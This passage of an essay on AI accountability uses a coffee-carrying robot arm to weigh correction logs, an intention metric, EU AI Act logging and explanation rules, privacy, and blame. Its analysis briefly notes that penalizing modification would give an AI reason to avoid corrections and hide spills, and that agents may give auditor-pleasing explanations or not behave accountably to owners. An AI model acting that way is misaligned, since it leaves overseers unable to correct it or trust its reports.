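The two corrections cancel exactly. Anyone who looked only at the current weights would see the maker's original 0.8 and might conclude that nobody had ever corrected the arm. Ana, who remembers pushing it, might conclude that it had ignored her. With the dated corrections, people can see that the arm learned from Ana and that a later correction reversed the change.

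They can also test some alternatives. If Ben hadn't pushed the arm on Tuesday, w would have been 1.3 and the arm would have taken the long route on Wednesday. If neither of them had ever touched it, w would have been 0.8 and the arm would have taken the short route. So Ben's push changed Wednesday's route, but only back to the one the arm would have taken as shipped.

The record doesn't include Ben's reason for pushing the arm. Suppose someone asks him, and he explains that the long route carried coffee over his drawings. The arm has no feature for drawings, so it inferred from his push that the laptop mattered less. Ana and Ben made opposite corrections, but for the same reason: neither wanted coffee on their work. The 2017 critics said an agent couldn't get this kind of fact from behaviour alone, but the arm could have got it by asking Ben on Tuesday.

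The record also can't show whether Ben knew he was undoing Ana's correction, unless the arm told him and noted that it did. It can't show whether the long route would have prevented this spill. It also can't establish whose wishes should have come first. The office has to decide that, and its decision may become a norm.

It might decide that the arm must ask before it reverses another person's correction, and that cups must have lids on when they are moved. The lids protect both the laptop and the drawings. The arm has to ask only when two people's corrections conflict, which adds less bureaucracy than requiring approval for every push.

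### Whether the arm was trying to spill

People judge a deliberate spill more harshly than an accidental one, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to look for evidence of intention after an agent has caused harm. It doesn't require the agent to have goals that anyone can read. It compares the agent's policy with the policies that would make the harm most and least likely:

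agency = highest possible probability − lowest possible probability

intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest possible probability) / agency

Agency measures how much any agent could have affected the outcome. The intention quotient runs from 0, for an agent that avoids the harm as well as possible, to 1, for an agent that pursues it as well as possible. When agency is low, the quotient means little, because no agent could have changed the outcome much.

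Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of a spill is 10% on the short route and 2% on the long one. An arm that takes the short route has an intention quotient of (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 1, which on its own would suggest that it meant to spill. But the agency is only 0.08. In a test case where a simulated car hits a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba required an agency of at least 0.5, along with a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention or at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The thesis describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and recommends that the people concerned agree on them beforehand. The car's quotient was 0.73 and its agency 0.18, so there wasn't enough evidence either way.

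The method then examines similar situations in which the agent's choice would have mattered more. For the car, these might differ in how slippery the road was or whether a parked truck hid the pedestrian. For the arm, an investigator might imagine a crowded table, where the short route leads to a spill 90% of the time and the long one 5% of the time, so agency is 0.85. If the arm has no feature for crowding, it will still take the short route, and its quotient will still be 1. With enough cases like this, the method would report evidence of intention.

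That conclusion would be wrong, because the arm didn't know about the crowd. Cano Córdoba claims only that an agent "shows evidence of" intending something, since the method leaves out the agent's beliefs. The record supplies some of that missing information by listing what the arm perceived and how it scored each route. An investigator can see that the arm counted the laptop against the short route and never considered the crowd. The fault is then a missing feature, which is the maker's responsibility.

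### Who has to answer

People can be accountable both to whoever gave them a task and to whoever they harm. Lechterman cites research that found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The arm's maker could likewise satisfy the office manager who bought the arm and still owe Ana an explanation.

Philosophers disagree about whether the arm itself could owe her one. Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because it lacks the mental states that blame requires but people can still sanction it by modifying or deleting it. On a rival view, an agent can be accountable only for what it is responsible for, which would exclude the arm.

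Much of this depends on whether modifying a machine is a sanction. Setting w back to 1.3 would protect Ana's laptop, so it is a useful remedy, but it wouldn't penalize the arm, because the arm's reward doesn't depend on keeping its weights. A designer could penalize the arm by lowering its score each time somebody modified it, but that would also give it a reason to avoid corrections and conceal spills. It seems better to let the arm supply the account and have people answer for it.

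In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that this is always possible with current systems, because people make deliberate choices at every stage. In the spill, the maker chose the features and the starting weights. The office let anyone retrain the arm, Ana and Ben pushed it, and nobody checked what it had learned by Wednesday. For each of them, Hilbert would ask whether the choice was theirs, whether it helped cause a harm they could have foreseen, and how large their share of the responsibility should be.

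*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less confident. It argues that where many agents rely on one another, a chain of responsibility may have no unique end, and people may have to settle for a reasonable compromise. The spill is a small example, since removing Ben's push changes the route but removing both pushes doesn't. This view is closer to Hilbert's than it looks, because Hilbert accepts that courts divide shares by a rule rather than by measuring them. Courts still have to choose that rule, though a record helps them apply it.

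Sometimes even the list of people is uncertain. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that software agents don't reliably behave as though they were accountable to their owners, and identified the lack of verifiable identity and reliable authentication as part of the problem. A robot arm can detect a push without identifying who pushed it. If it guesses who it was from the camera image, the record should label the name as a guess.

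### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that deals with such records. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

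| Part of the Act | What it requires | Records or reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's lifetime | Records |
| Article 13, transparency | Instructions that help whoever uses the system to interpret its output | General information, not reasons for each decision |
| Article 14, human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Neither |
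| Article 86, explanation | An explanation of an individual decision, for the person it affects | Reasons |

The logging rule in *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires records of events that make a system traceable enough for its intended purpose. A developer could record every push and movement under this rule and still leave out the routes the arm rejected and why it rejected them.

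*Article 86*, published by the European Commission, gives people a limited right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation must then explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Someone turned down for a job could use this right, but Ana couldn't use it for a spill. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people probably can't rely on it until December 2027, when the rules that define which systems are high-risk begin to apply.

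The arm falls under separate rules for machinery. The 2026 regulation moved machines out of the Act's main requirements and requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight, but Article 86 is not among the rules listed. Eurogip, a French workplace-safety organisation, notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery don't exist yet, though the general safety requirements still apply.

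It's unclear whether a coffee arm would count as high-risk. Under the regulation, a system meant only for convenience or automation doesn't have a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The maker could argue that learning where to carry a cup is a convenience, and Ana could reply that a failure would endanger her laptop.

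The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers goes further in IEEE 7001, its voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a system explains its most recent action when a user asks. At level 4, it can also explain what it would do in a situation the user describes. These two levels roughly match the "why" and "what if" questions that Cranefield and Oren want agents to answer. The simulated shopping robot from 2019 could already answer simple versions of both.

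Explanations have a practical use for people like Ana. Austria's ministry of social affairs (Sozialministerium) points out in a manual for businesses that people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court. Hilbert suggests another way to help them. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume that it was defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care. Companies would then have good reason to keep records, since they would struggle to defend themselves without them.

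### The privacy of the people it learns from

A complete record of the arm also shows when Ana and Ben were at their desks, how they move and whose corrections they reversed. Cranefield and Oren point out that one agent may work for several people at once, so an account given to one can expose another. Lechterman, following the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, gives privacy as one reason full transparency is often undesirable.

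The arm could store "user 1" and "user 2" and leave the names with someone who releases them only for an inquiry. It could also keep measurements, such as the distance to the laptop, and delete the video. But Ben's drawings appeared only in the video, because the arm had no measurement for them. If the arm deletes the video each night, nobody can check his explanation on Wednesday. Keeping the video for a few days after each correction would be a reasonable compromise, because a correction is when a missing feature is most likely to matter.

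Deleting entries can also make w impossible to explain. If Ana leaves the company and asks it to erase her data, her push may still affect w after its entry is gone. The company could retrain the arm without her correction, or keep an anonymous entry that records only the correction's size and date. European data protection law also applies to these records, but according to *The Right to Explanation* (2025), the law's articles on automated decisions mainly give people a right to information and don't establish a right to a detailed explanation.

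### Blaming the last person to touch the arm

The entry closest to the spill has Ben's name on it. A maker that wanted to avoid paying could point to the record, and many people would find it convincing. This becomes easier the more carefully an arm records its users' corrections, especially if the record leaves out the maker's own decisions.

Hilbert's account could make this worse, because it lets a clear warning move responsibility from the designer to the user. The maker could print in the manual that every push changes the arm's future behaviour. But people who corrected a learning arm in the 2017 experiment found its response no easier to anticipate than that of an arm that learned nothing, and a warning does little for someone who can't tell what a push will teach. Hilbert also makes responsibility depend on how specific a person's intention was and what they could have foreseen. Ben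 intended to protect his drawings, while the maker could easily have foreseen that two people in an office would disagree.

The record should therefore start with the maker's choices, including the features, the starting weights, the size of each change and the rule for conflicting corrections. It should also show what the arm told Ben before it learned from him. If the arm had warned him that his push would undo Ana's correction and he had pushed anyway, he would deserve more of the blame.

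### Explanations for the auditor

An agent or a company may give reasons that sound good because someone will read them. Article 86 asks for "clear and meaningful explanations", but an organisation could satisfy most readers with a clear explanation unrelated to the decision. Lechterman adds that competing standards let companies pick the ones that burden them least, and that people can fully account for following terrible orders. Good records also don't prevent bad design, since an arm's maker could keep flawless records of a badly designed arm.

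Auditors can rely less on the wording if they can rerun decisions themselves. If the record holds the arm's inputs and the version of its reward, an auditor can run Wednesday's decision again with w at 1.3 and see the route change. Auditors can pick the decisions at random, so that the company can't prepare only the good ones. This works well for an arm that adds up a few weights. For a large neural network, the company would have to keep the whole model as it was on the day of the decision, and the auditor would also need faithfulness tests.
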